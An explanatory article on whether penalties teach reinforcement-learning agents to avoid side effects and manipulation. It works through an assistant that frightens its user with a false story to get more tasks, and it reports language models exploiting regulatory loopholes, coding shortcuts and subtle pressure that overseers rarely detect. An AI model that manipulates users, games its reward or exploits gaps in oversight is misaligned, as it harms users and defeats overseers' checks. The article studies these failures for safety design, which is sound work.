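# Do penalties for side effects and manipulation teach a learning optimizer restraint?

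## The hope that a penalty will teach restraint

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Such a system can do harm that its designers never meant to encourage, and one common proposal is to subtract points whenever it does. If the penalty is large enough, the system should learn to stop causing the harm. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have applied this idea mainly to the manipulation of people and to side effects, which are changes to the world that the task did not require and that its reward does not count.

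### An assistant that can manipulate its user

Imagine a software assistant that works for one user, one step per working day. Its reward counts the tasks that the user hands over to it, and honest work earns it 1 per step. The assistant can also frighten the user with a false story about lost files, after which the user hands over more tasks and the reward goes up. This is manipulation: influencing a person's beliefs, wants or decisions in ways the person would not endorse. (Definitions differ, and the differences begin to matter once somebody has to write a penalty.)

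The assistant is an agent, a system that chooses actions over time and collects a reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Always work honestly" is one policy, and "tell the false story on the first day, then work honestly" is another. To compare policies, researchers model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that still matters. For the assistant, this includes whether the user believes the false story, because that belief affects how many tasks arrive tomorrow.

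Ranking policies requires turning each policy's stream of rewards into a single number. The horizon is how many future steps the agent's objective counts. An honest assistant that earns 1 per step earns 10 over a horizon of 10 steps. If the future has no end, the plain sum is infinite for honest and dishonest policies alike. Designers therefore often use a discount factor, γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, the honest assistant's rewards are worth 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. With γ = 0.99, they add up to 100. The average-reward criterion instead ranks policies by their long-run reward per step, which is 1 for honest work. The choice affects how much a one-time loss counts. A loss of 50 is five times the honest total at γ = 0.9 and half of it at γ = 0.99, and it has no effect on a long-run average.

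The penalty enters as a subtraction on every step:

score = reward − λ × penalty

Here the penalty is the amount of harm that some formula measures on that step, and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much each unit of measured harm subtracts from the reward. Suppose a day of manipulation earns 3 where honest work earns 1, and the formula measures the manipulation as one unit of harm. With λ = 1, manipulation still scores higher, 2 to 1. With λ = 5, it scores −2, and honest work scores higher. This comparison assumes that the user has forgotten the story by the next morning. If the false belief lasts, the extra tasks continue, and one day's scores are no longer enough to tell which policy is better.

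### The argument in steps

The argument concerns a fixed penalty, one whose rule and weight stay the same while the agent learns. Restraint means not taking the penalized kind of action although it is available, and a harmful policy is one that does take it at some point. The hope then runs as follows:

1. The penalty registers the harm: when the agent does the harmful thing, the measured amount goes up.
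2. The penalty makes every harmful policy score worse than some restrained policy.
3. The learner moves toward higher-scoring policies, and does not settle while a better one remains.
4. Therefore the learner ends in restraint.

The reasoning holds if every harmful policy scores lower than some restrained policy. An MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 always has a best policy, and under this condition the best policy cannot be harmful. Exceptions matter because if a penalty removes the advantage of crude lies but one subtle kind of pressure on the user still raises the score, a learner that keeps improving its score will end up using that pressure. The claim that the penalty registers the harm makes the condition plausible, since a penalty that stays at zero lowers no policy's score.

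Each premise can fail. Registration fails if the formula compares the world with the wrong reference point, if a capable agent can keep the measured number low while its real influence grows, or if nobody can define manipulation in a formula. The claim about scores fails if λ is too small. It can also fail when λ is large, because the agent may incur a single penalty for a gain that continues for years, or its objective may be a long-run average, which no finite total penalty can change. A manipulate-and-recover policy can also defeat it by doing the damage, collecting the gain and then restoring whatever the penalty measures. The claim about learning fails if training settles on a harmful policy before finding a better, restrained one, or if the habits an agent learned in training do not carry over to new situations.

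Versions of this argument are easy to find, though no single paper is its source. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the hope of low-impact AI as giving a system an incentive not to change the world drastically, simply because doing so is a large impact. Two prominent reinforcement-learning researchers, Silver and Sutton (2025), offer a more optimistic version in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They suggest that an agent learning from its own experience could recognise when it is causing people concern or distress and change its behaviour to avoid that. Unlike a fixed penalty, their proposal would also let signs of human concern alter the reward function itself, for example before a paperclip-making system has used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with how people revise the goals they set one another, and concede that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

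### Where the problem came from

Concern about agents that finish the job but leave a mess predates modern machine learning. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) described a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. They worked in classical planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and they proposed constraints on what the agent may do. A "dont-disturb" constraint overrides the user's orders, so the agent must refuse any task it can't complete without breaking the constraint. Under a "restore" constraint, the agent must clean up by the time it finishes, unless doing so conflicts with the order. This scheme doesn't trade harm against reward, but a person has to write down each condition that the agent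 must protect.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made side effects a named research problem in machine learning by listing "avoiding negative side effects" among five practical problems. Its example is a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward does not depend on the vase. The paper proposed an "impact regularizer", a penalty on change to the environment, and credited an earlier informal discussion to Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012).

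Armstrong and a co-author developed the idea in a paper dated 2015. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) gave the agent an ordinary goal, such as filtering spam, minus a weighted penalty for how far the world departs from one in which nobody had ever switched the agent on. They saw early that a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty, so they capped the goal at a level the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty and left the penalty uncapped. A spam filter with such a goal would gain very little by shutting down the internet once its filtering was excellent.

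Later proposals mostly keep the same basic form. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write it as the specified reward minus λ times the deviation of the actual state of the world from a baseline state. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, the two best-known impact measures, differ in how they compute that deviation.

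### Why a general penalty and not a list

A designer who foresees that the robot might break the vase can subtract points for breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues argue that there may be many kinds of "vase", such as an electrical socket the robot could short out or a wall it could damage, and that identifying all of them may not be feasible. The list also has to grow as the agent becomes more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a designer who adds "and don't kill anyone" to the goal, then finds that a more powerful system needs further clauses about imprisonment, happiness and perceived liberty. Leike and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, therefore asked for a general heuristic against side effects, especially those that are hard to reverse.

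Knocking over furniture is bad in many tasks, so a penalty that works for a cleaning robot might also work for a painting robot. And a random disruption is more likely to hurt than to help, because people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves. Lindner and his co-authors take this last point from earlier work by Shah and others, and conclude that penalizing large changes roughly approximates the part of the reward that designers find hardest to write.

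A penalty for side effects may still require some account of human values. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who helped to develop relative reachability, described work on side effects as a minimal form of value alignment, one that avoids catastrophe without capturing everything that people want. But she thought that a useful impact measure probably cannot be neutral about human values. For example, whether tipping a bucket of water into a swimming pool counts as a side effect depends on whether anyone needed that particular water.

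Designers also prefer a penalty to an outright ban because some tasks require damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts an agent that could walk around a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so a ban on all irreversible acts would forbid the omelette too. A penalty with a suitable weight outweighs the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for making the omelette.

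This flexibility is in tension with the hope for restraint, because an agent will accept a penalty of this kind when the gain is large enough. That may be tolerable for ordinary side effects, since the shortcut through the vase gains so little. Manipulation is a harder case because the assistant's false story is what brings in the extra tasks, so the gain may be large.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

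Whether a penalty works depends on what the best-scoring policy is, whether learning finds that policy, and whether the penalty measures the right thing. It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another.

We can work out the best-scoring policy mathematically, without any learning. Lindner and colleagues define the side effects they study as those that would remain even if an oracle supplied the optimal policy for the given reward. If the assistant's optimal policy includes manipulation, better training makes the assistant manipulate more reliably.

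Even a flawless reward function may fail to teach an agent restraint. An agent that learns purely by trial and error has to do the harmful thing, or a simulated version of it, before the penalty can teach it anything. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes (2025) points out that many agents choose their plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can differ from the actual reward in situations unlike those of training. He gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, although the brain's own reward signal would score the drug highly. In an artificial agent, the estimate could differ in the other direction, so that the agent favors a plan the reward function would penalize. The penalty would arrive only after the agent had carried out the plan, which is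 too late if the plan was to edit the reward function.

Byrnes describes a fitness assistant whose reward depends on the steps a wearable tracker records. The assistant could raise its score by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. A penalty also depends on a measurement, and an agent can exploit gaps in that measurement in the same way.

A recent experiment with language models suggests that a heavier penalty may do little to prevent behaviour the penalty doesn't cover. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained models to score well under simulated versions of 32 real regulations, after removing the later amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then multiplied the negative terms in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first loophole, but even at 20 times the original weight the model found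 most of the historical ones. The most likely explanation is that the penalties covered breaches the rule-makers had foreseen, whereas a loophole complies with the rules as written, so there was often no penalty to increase. In the environment for airline tickets, one trained model planned to buy a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and leave the journey early. It advised travellers to take only hand luggage and to keep their frequent-flyer accounts off the booking, because the airline could suspend those accounts as a punishment.

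## How large a penalty must be, and who sets it

Suppose the formula registers every harmful act, which the penalties in the loophole experiment did not. The hope is then correct for a large class of problems, and a short calculation shows how large the weight λ must be.

### The deterrence condition

Take an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a fixed starting state and a discount factor below 1. For each policy, add up the expected discounted rewards to get its total reward, and do the same with the measured harm to get its total harm. The policy's score is then

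total reward − λ × total harm

Suppose that at least one restrained policy exists and that restrained policies have a total harm of zero. Suppose also that every harmful policy has a total harm of at least h, where h is greater than zero. Let G be the largest amount by which any harmful policy out-earns the best restrained one. A harmful policy can then outscore the best restrained policy by at most G − λh, which is negative when

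λ > G / h

Above that weight, only restrained policies are optimal. The threshold is finite because G is finite. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, no policy's return can exceed another's by more than (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

In the earlier example, the assistant's user forgets the false story overnight, so every day presents the same situation and a deterministic policy manipulates either every day or never. With γ = 0.9, manipulation earns a total of 30 and does a total of 10 units of harm, while honest work earns 10. The threshold is therefore (30 − 10)/10 = 2. In more complex problems, G/h can overstate the threshold, because the most profitable harmful policy may do more than the minimum harm. The exact threshold is the largest ratio of extra reward to total harm among the harmful policies.

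Randomized policies complicate this slightly. A policy that manipulates with a probability of one in a million has a total harm close to zero, so no minimum h covers every randomized policy. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) describe a similar problem for rewards in *IncentRL*, where randomized policies can come arbitrarily close to optimal without being optimal. The condition still holds because an optimal policy randomizes only among actions that are each optimal. If a randomized harmful policy were optimal, some deterministic harmful policy would be optimal too, and there are only finitely many deterministic harmful policies, so they have a minimum h.

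*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result in control theory, for a deterministic system with a fixed penalty for entering a failure state. Some states are not failures themselves but lead to failure whatever the controller does, as when a car is too close to a wall to stop. If there is an upper limit on how long failure can take from such states, any penalty above some finite size makes every optimal controller avoid failure wherever it is avoidable and do the task as well as the best controller under an outright ban. The required penalty grows with the delay before failure, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late.

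### Below the threshold, the penalty is a price

Wu and his co-authors work through a single decision in which raising the penalty's weight doesn't change the agent's best choice until the weight reaches a threshold. One action earns nothing and incurs no penalty. The other earns 1 and has an unweighted penalty of log 4, about 1.39. At weights of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the agent does best to take the rewarding action, so the unweighted penalty stays at 1.39 while the score falls from 1 to 0.65 to 0.31. At a weight of about 0.72, the best choice switches to the other action and the penalty drops to zero.

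If frightening the user earned the assistant a reward of 10 on the last day of a quarter, a weight of 5 would deter manipulation on ordinary days but fail on that one. A weight that works today can also fail later because the rewards have grown. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, models an agent that can either bring water to a thirsty person, for a reward of 3, or continue its own task. If neglecting the person carries a fixed penalty c, neglect becomes the better choice once the reward for the agent's own task exceeds 3 + c, so a penalty of 1,000 raises that threshold to 1,003.

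Balogh also proves that if the agent's values for its actions can lie anywhere between −M and M, a fixed penalty guarantees a permitted choice exactly when it is larger than 2M. With no limit on the values, no finite penalty is enough. This is a good reason to cap the task reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, since the designer can then work out a sufficient penalty in advance.

The shape of the penalty matters too. Suppose the assistant puts an amount of pressure x on the user and gains 2x from it. If the penalty is λx², the assistant does best at x = 1/λ, which is above zero for every finite weight λ. The first small bit of pressure adds almost nothing to the penalty, so no minimum h exists. If the penalty is λx instead, any weight above 2 removes the pressure entirely. This contrast is well known in optimization. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that smooth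 penalties such as quadratic ones typically match a hard constraint exactly only as the weight goes to infinity. For convex problems, *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that a penalty proportional to the excess over a limit gives the same solutions as the hard limit once the weight passes a finite value.

### When harm is only sometimes detected

So far, every harmful act has been penalized. If an overseer detects manipulation only with probability p, the expected penalty is multiplied by p, so the weight must be divided by p to compensate. The assistant's threshold of 2 becomes 20 if the overseer catches one manipulation in ten, and 200 if it catches one in a hundred.

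The penalty must be large enough for the harmful policy that is hardest to deter, so p should be the probability of detecting that policy. Suppose an overseer notices half of all crude lies but only 1% of subtle pressure, and each gains the assistant 2 per day. The penalty weight must exceed 4 to deter the lies and 200 to deter the pressure. At a weight of 20, the assistant does best to switch from lying to subtle pressure.

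In theory, a larger penalty can replace more frequent audits. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) proves this for a principal, the party who pays for the audits. If the principal raises the penalty by some factor and lowers the audit probability by the same factor, the agents' equilibrium behaviour and the expected penalty stay the same, but the audits cost less. By that reasoning, the cheapest policy is to audit very rarely and impose very large penalties.

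That advice did not carry over well to a system that learns from samples. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) trained a language model against an imperfect automatic scorer and audited some of its answers with a more trusted one. It kept the expected fine constant, with fines of 50, 20 and 5 at audit probabilities of 2%, 5% and 20%. Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. The model's win rate, as assessed by a judge, rose by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability. This is probably because a learner gets little usable information from a fine it almost never encounters, even when the average is right. The 1/p rule describes which policy is optimal, but a designer who relies on it should probably still prefer raising p to raising the fine.

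### Designing the reward so that only acceptable policies win

The threshold is easy to write down but hard to compute, because it depends on the best harmful policy and the best restrained one. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) study a designer who decides which actions are admissible in which states and can then raise or lower the reward for any action in any state. The designer wants every deterministic policy within a small margin of optimal to be admissible. The margin makes this a stronger requirement than the deterrence condition, and a more realistic one, since learners seldom find the exact optimum.

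A suitable reward provably exists whenever at least one admissible policy does. Finding the smallest change to the original reward is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases and most experts doubt that one exists. Even an approximate answer is hard to guarantee. The problem is hard because there may be exponentially many admissible policies, and the designer has to choose which one to make optimal. It becomes easy when actions don't affect later states, because the designer can then treat each state separately, lowering the high rewards of forbidden actions and raising the reward of the best admissible one.

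Under their bounds, the size of the change to the reward function, combined with the loss in task performance, grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the best policy overall and the best admissible one. One of their test environments has three goals worth 50, 10 and 5, and the action that leads toward the 50 is inadmissible. Their search algorithm chose a reward function that sends the agent to the goal worth 5, because making the 10 optimal would have required larger changes. On their combined measure, where lower is better, this scored 3.82, against 14.96 for requiring the best admissible policy. So a reward function can secure restraint and score well on this measure while still sacrificing some task performance.

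Wu and colleagues prove a limit on how much task reward an agent can lose because of a penalty. Their own penalty measures how far an action's likely outcomes differ from a preferred distribution of outcomes, but their theorems hold for any fixed penalty between 0 and some maximum C per step. The optimal policy under the penalty loses at most λC / (1 − γ) in original task reward.

They also give a condition under which the penalty doesn't change the optimal policy. Suppose that in every state one action is strictly best for the original task, beating every alternative by at least Δ in long-run reward. The original policy then stays optimal as long as λC / (1 − γ) is below Δ. This may suit designers who use a penalty as gentle guidance, but it is a warning for those who want restraint, because if manipulation was the best policy before, a weight that small provably leaves it in place. The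 condition is also conservative. For the forgetful user, Δ is 2, C is 1 and γ is 0.9, so it guarantees no change only for weights below 0.2, although the assistant keeps manipulating up to a weight of 2.

When the weight λ is large, the optimal policy's total penalty is within 2R / (λ(1 − γ)) of the lowest achievable total, where R is the largest size of a single reward. As λ grows without limit, the optimal policies approach the ones that do the task best among those that do the least harm. This amounts to restraint only if some available policy does no harm.

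Several small counterexamples show why the assumptions are needed. If two actions earn the same reward but have different penalties, any positive weight rules one of them out, so even a small penalty can change behaviour. If the preferred distribution gives zero probability to something that may happen, the penalty is infinite and none of the bounds apply. The relevant penalty is the total over time. In one example, an action has a penalty of 0 now and 1 on every later step, while another has a penalty of 1 now and 0 afterwards. At γ = 0.9 the discounted totals are 9 and 1, so an agent that avoided the immediate penalty would choose the far more harmful action.

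### Too little and too much

Although any weight above the threshold works, an enormous one is safe only if the formula measures exactly zero harm from honest work, which is unlikely for any general formula. Honest work also changes what the user believes, for instance when the assistant reports that a job is finished. Suppose the formula measures 0.1 units of harm on an honest day and 1 unit on a day of manipulation. The assistant can also do nothing, for a reward and a penalty of zero. The table gives the scores for one day, both when the formula registers every manipulation and when it registers only one in five.

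| Weight λ | Honest work | Manipulation, always registered | Manipulation, registered one time in five | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | −0.2 | −9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 20 | −1 | −17 | −1 | 0 |

With reliable measurement, honest work is the best choice for penalty weights (λ) between about 2.2 and 10. Below that range the assistant manipulates, and above it the assistant does nothing. When the formula misses four out of five manipulations, no weight makes honest work the best choice, because manipulation is best up to a weight of 15 and doing nothing is best beyond it. The designer then needs to improve the measurement, since adjusting λ can't solve the problem.

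According to *CSPO*, very large penalty weights can also make the learning signal noisier during training and lead to overly conservative behaviour. But a penalty can be too weak to work, and *hacktrace* (2026) reports that only the stronger penalties suppressed a coding model's shortcuts.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest penalty that keeps an agent safe whatever the task. They study problems without discounting in which the agent must end up in one of several final states, some of them unsafe. In their simplest example, the agent loses 1 for every step, and an unsafe state is closer than the goal. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also only 1, the agent's optimal policy is to go straight there, because that ends the losses sooner. With a penalty above 2, the optimal policy is to walk to the goal instead.

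The paper's general formula sets the reward for an unsafe ending at (R_min − R_max) × D / C. R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards. D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish, and C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely. With rewards between −1 and 0, D = 20 and C = 0.5, the penalty is 40. The penalty must be much larger if the agent can barely control the environment. The paper presents this level as exact, although in its example a weaker penalty, calculated without D, also gave safe policies.

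Since D and C are hard to measure, the researchers let the learning algorithm set the penalty from the gap between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far. The designer no longer has to choose the penalty, but it then depends on the agent's own estimates, which are poor early in training, when the agent makes most of its mistakes.

### A weight that responds to observed harm

When a designer will accept a little harm in exchange for useful work, a fixed penalty weight can't reliably produce that tradeoff. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one that earns 1 and leads to failure. The designer will tolerate the risky action 10% of the time. With their discount factor, the agent always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10,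 the two actions score the same, so an agent that always fails scores as well as one that fails 10% of the time.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight move instead. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, several overseers give each proposed action a score. The penalty is the sum, over all the overseers, of the absolute difference between the score for that action and the score for a harmless baseline action, such as deferring to a person. (They adapt this from attainable utility preservation.) The agent takes the action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty. Somebody then observes the actual loss, a number between 0 and 1, and the weight changes:

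λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a fully harmful step raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. The designer only has to decide how much harm is acceptable instead of guessing the right weight.

The guarantee rests on a version of the deterrence condition. If every action other than the baseline has a positive penalty, and there are finitely many states and actions, then there is a finite weight L at which the agent always takes the baseline action. L is the largest ratio of extra utility to penalty. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n steps is at most

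α + ((L − λ(0)) / η + 1) / n

where λ(0) is the starting weight, which must not exceed L + η. The proof adds up the updates. Losses above α push the weight up, but it can't climb far past L, because the agent does no harm there. The total excess loss is therefore limited, and its share of the average shrinks as the steps accumulate. No assumption about how the situations arise is needed, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them.

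The bound applies only to an average, so it still allows a long run of manipulation, as the example of the forgetful user shows. Suppose honest work is the baseline, L = 2, and λ starts at 0. Under the update rule above, the assistant manipulates the user on each of the first 22 days, until the weight passes 2. It then works honestly for 19 days while the weight drifts down, manipulates once, and repeats that cycle forever, so the long-run rate of manipulation is exactly the tolerated 5%. Overman and Bayati use a similar two-action example to prove that the initial run of harm is unavoidable for this rule, up to constant factors. Setting α to zero makes the assistant stop manipulating the forgetful user permanently, but only after 20 manipulations. That may be acceptable for minor annoyances, but not for disasters, where even one is too many, and their paper describes the method as poorly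 suited to very rare catastrophes.

The quality of the oversight also affects the result. To exclude only the harmful actions, a weight of B/κ, which is lower than L, may be enough, where B is the largest utility advantage over the baseline and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. If the overseers' errors add up to at most σ, the safe weight rises to B / (κ − 2σ), where κ is now the smallest penalty that error-free scores would give any harmful action. With B = 2 and κ = 1, total errors of 0.4 raise the safe weight from 2 to 10, and at 0.5 no finite weight is guaranteed to be safe. Errors in the observed loss are worse in one respect, because although random errors average out, reports that consistently understate the harm can let the true average stay above α indefinitely by the amount they understate it.

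### Forbidding harm instead of pricing it

The alternative to a penalty is a rule that removes harmful actions from the agent's choices, as the "dont-disturb" constraint of Weld and Etzioni did. Balogh proves what such a rule can guarantee if it also accounts for later harm. For each state, he defines the lowest level of harm that the agent can be sure never to exceed, whatever happens next, if it acts well from then on. A "future-preserving gate" allows only actions after which the agent can still be sure of staying within that level. The agent may choose whichever of these actions brings the most reward.

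Under the theorem, the harm at every later step stays at or below the level guaranteed at the start. This holds on every possible continuation, not only on average, no matter how large the agent's own reward becomes or how its policy keeps learning. A learned approximation of the gate is enough if its error stays below a fixed margin.

The gate must look ahead. Suppose the only available water is poisoned and the agent has two steps left to serve a thirsty person. If it spends the first step on its own task, it hurts nobody yet, but on the last step it can only hand over poison or miss the deadline. The gate therefore allows it only to replace the water. Balogh compared the rules from 162 starting situations in two small simulated worlds, using an agent that always took the permitted action with the highest immediate reward. The agent did avoidable harm in 144 situations without a gate, 18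 with a gate that checked only immediate harm, and none with the future-preserving gate. Its average return from its own rewards fell from 68.67 without a gate to 22.73 with the future-preserving gate.

This guarantee requires much more knowledge than a penalty does: a finite world described in advance, a correct model of what each action can lead to, and a correct list of what counts as harm. When Balogh allowed two people to ask for water at once, the old description included only one of them. The gate then let the agent spend a step on its own task, even though the one remaining step was not enough to serve both people.

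## One-time penalties against lasting gains

With discounting, a large enough penalty weight always works, but it may have to be enormous if the harm keeps bringing in reward long after the penalty. Suppose the assistant tells its user the false story about lost files once, incurring a one-time penalty F, and the user never forgets it. The user then hands over more tasks, so the assistant earns an extra g on every later step.

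### When a single lie is worth the penalty

With discounting, the extra reward is worth g + γg + γ²g and so on, which adds up to g / (1 − γ). Lying is therefore the better policy when

g / (1 − γ) > F

Suppose the one-time penalty F is 100 and the lie brings an extra reward g of 1 each day. With a discount factor γ of 0.98, the discounted extra reward adds up to 50, so the assistant does best to stay honest. At γ = 0.995 it adds up to 200, and the assistant does best to lie on the first day, because waiting would discount the net gain of 100. The break-even point is γ = 1 − g/F, which is 0.99 here. A designer who raises the discount factor to make the assistant plan further ahead can therefore turn a restrained agent into a manipulative one, even if the lie, the user and the penalty stay the same.

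If the agent adds up rewards over its H remaining steps without discounting, lying increases its total reward when Hg > F, which here requires more than 100 remaining steps. An agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps would lie at the first step, but it would stay honest if its first chance to lie came with 80 steps left. A test that introduces the chance to lie late in an episode could therefore make an agent look restrained even though it would have lied at the start.

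The forgetful user was easier to protect because each new gain required a new lie and a new penalty, so the discount factor cancelled out of the threshold. A belief that fades over time is an intermediate case. If the user has a chance q of dropping the false belief each night, one lie earns extra reward worth g / (1 − γ(1 − q)), which never exceeds g/q however patient the agent is. The table shows the value F must exceed to deter the lie when g = 1. The middle column assumes q = 0.02, so the belief lasts 50 days on average.

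| How the agent values the future | User forgets overnight | Belief lasts 50 days on average | User never forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1 | 8.5 | 10 |
| γ = 0.98 | 1 | 25 | 50 |
| γ = 0.995 | 1 | 40 | 200 |
| γ = 0.999 | 1 | 48 | 1,000 |
| Average reward | 1 | 50 | No finite penalty |

A large one-time penalty can deter even a patient optimizer unless the gain from manipulation lasts. If a designer knows that no benefit of manipulation lasts more than a couple of months, they can choose one penalty that deters it at every discount factor. That limit is harder to know for an assistant that could persuade its user to cancel every competing service.

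The designer could also penalize the assistant for each day the user still believes the story. A daily penalty above g deters the lie at any discount factor and under the average-reward criterion. But the formula must then detect the false belief for as long as it lasts, and the assistant can end the penalty by correcting the belief after collecting some of the profit.

*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) proves that people who game subsidies by pretending to have different preferences cannot benefit before a certain time step. This loosely resembles the finite-horizon case, but the person pretending loses something at every step, and the bound does not cover what happens later.

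### What a long-run average leaves out

Under the average-reward criterion, honest work scores 1. After n steps, the assistant that lied once has averaged 2 − 100/n, which is 1 after 100 steps, 1.99 after 10,000, and 2 in the limit. Raising the penalty to a million makes the average take longer to recover but leaves its limit at 2, so no finite F deters the lie.

The criterion also fails to rule out harm that gains the agent nothing. Suppose the assistant deletes the user's files one day, takes a penalty of 100, and otherwise works honestly. Its average reward after n steps is 1 − 100/n, which approaches 1, so this policy is optimal, as honest work is. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) notes that rewards collected in a finite time don't affect the long-run average. Even an endless series of harmful acts can leave that average unchanged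 if the acts become rare enough. An assistant that deletes files on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has done it about √n times by day n, so its average loss is about 100/√n, which shrinks to zero.

A nearly restrained policy can also have a very different long-run average from a fully restrained one. In the example of the user who never forgets, an assistant that tells the false story with a probability of one in a million each day will eventually tell it, so its long-run average is 2, while the average of an assistant that never lies is 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make learning by small policy adjustments inefficient.

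This matters even if few designers explicitly choose the average-reward criterion. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) reports that reinforcement-learning methods for tasks without an end commonly use a discount factor close to 1 to approximate the long-run average. In the example, that means moving γ toward and perhaps past 0.99.

### Gain, bias and Blackwell optimality

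Mathematicians have stricter criteria for choosing among policies with the same long-run average reward per step. They call this average the policy's "gain" (separate from the extra reward g). A gain-optimal policy has the highest possible gain, and several policies may share it. A policy's "bias" is the sum, over the whole future, of the reward on each step minus the gain. It measures how much reward the policy collects above or below its long-run average before it settles into its long-run behaviour. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the gain-optimal ones. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states that every bias-optimal policy is gain-optimal, but the reverse need not hold.

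Honest work has a gain of 1 and a bias of 0. Deleting the files once and then working honestly has the same gain but a bias of −100, so bias optimality rules it out. The profitable lie also has a bias of −100, but its gain is 2. Since bias only settles ties between policies with the highest gain, the lie ranks above honest work.

Blackwell optimality is stricter still. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. This can separate policies that tie on both gain and bias. Suppose a harmful act incurs a penalty of 100 today and earns the assistant an extra 100 tomorrow. Its gain and bias equal those of honest work, but its discounted value relative to honest work is 100γ − 100. This is negative for every γ below 1, so the act is ruled out under Blackwell optimality. If the extra 100 comes first and the penalty a day later, the sign flips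 and the harmful act is preferred. A penalty slightly above 100 would reverse that preference for discount factors close to 1.

*Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) places these criteria on a scale, with gain optimality at the bottom, bias optimality one step up and Blackwell optimality at the top. Moving up the scale rules out pointless harm, but not the lie that brings a lasting gain. That lie is optimal at every discount factor above 0.99, so it is Blackwell-optimal.

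A finite MDP always has a Blackwell-optimal policy. The difference between any two policies' discounted values is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so it can change sign only finitely often. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, their ranking stops changing beyond some discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every finite MDP has a "Blackwell discount factor" below 1, above which any policy that is optimal with discounting is also Blackwell-optimal. For the unforgetting user, this factor is 1 − g/F. Raising the penalty F from 100 to 1,000 raises it from 0.99 to 0.999, but agents with higher discount factors still lie.

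### When influence changes the ratings

In the cases so far, the designer has fixed the penalty in advance. Many systems instead take their reward from people's reactions, which an agent can change by influencing those people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a dynamic-reward MDP, which has a reward function for each "cognitive state" the person can be in, rather than the single reward function of an ordinary MDP. The cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both this state and the outside world.

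The same action can now get different scores depending on which version of the person scores it. A recommender system that learns from clicks adds up the scores the person gives at the time of each step. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "real-time reward", one of eight they compare.

In their main example, a system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state. Over two steps, constant exposure totals −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so for horizons of three steps or more the optimal policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. If his first rating were −1,000, exposure would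 need 13 steps to score higher than leaving him alone.

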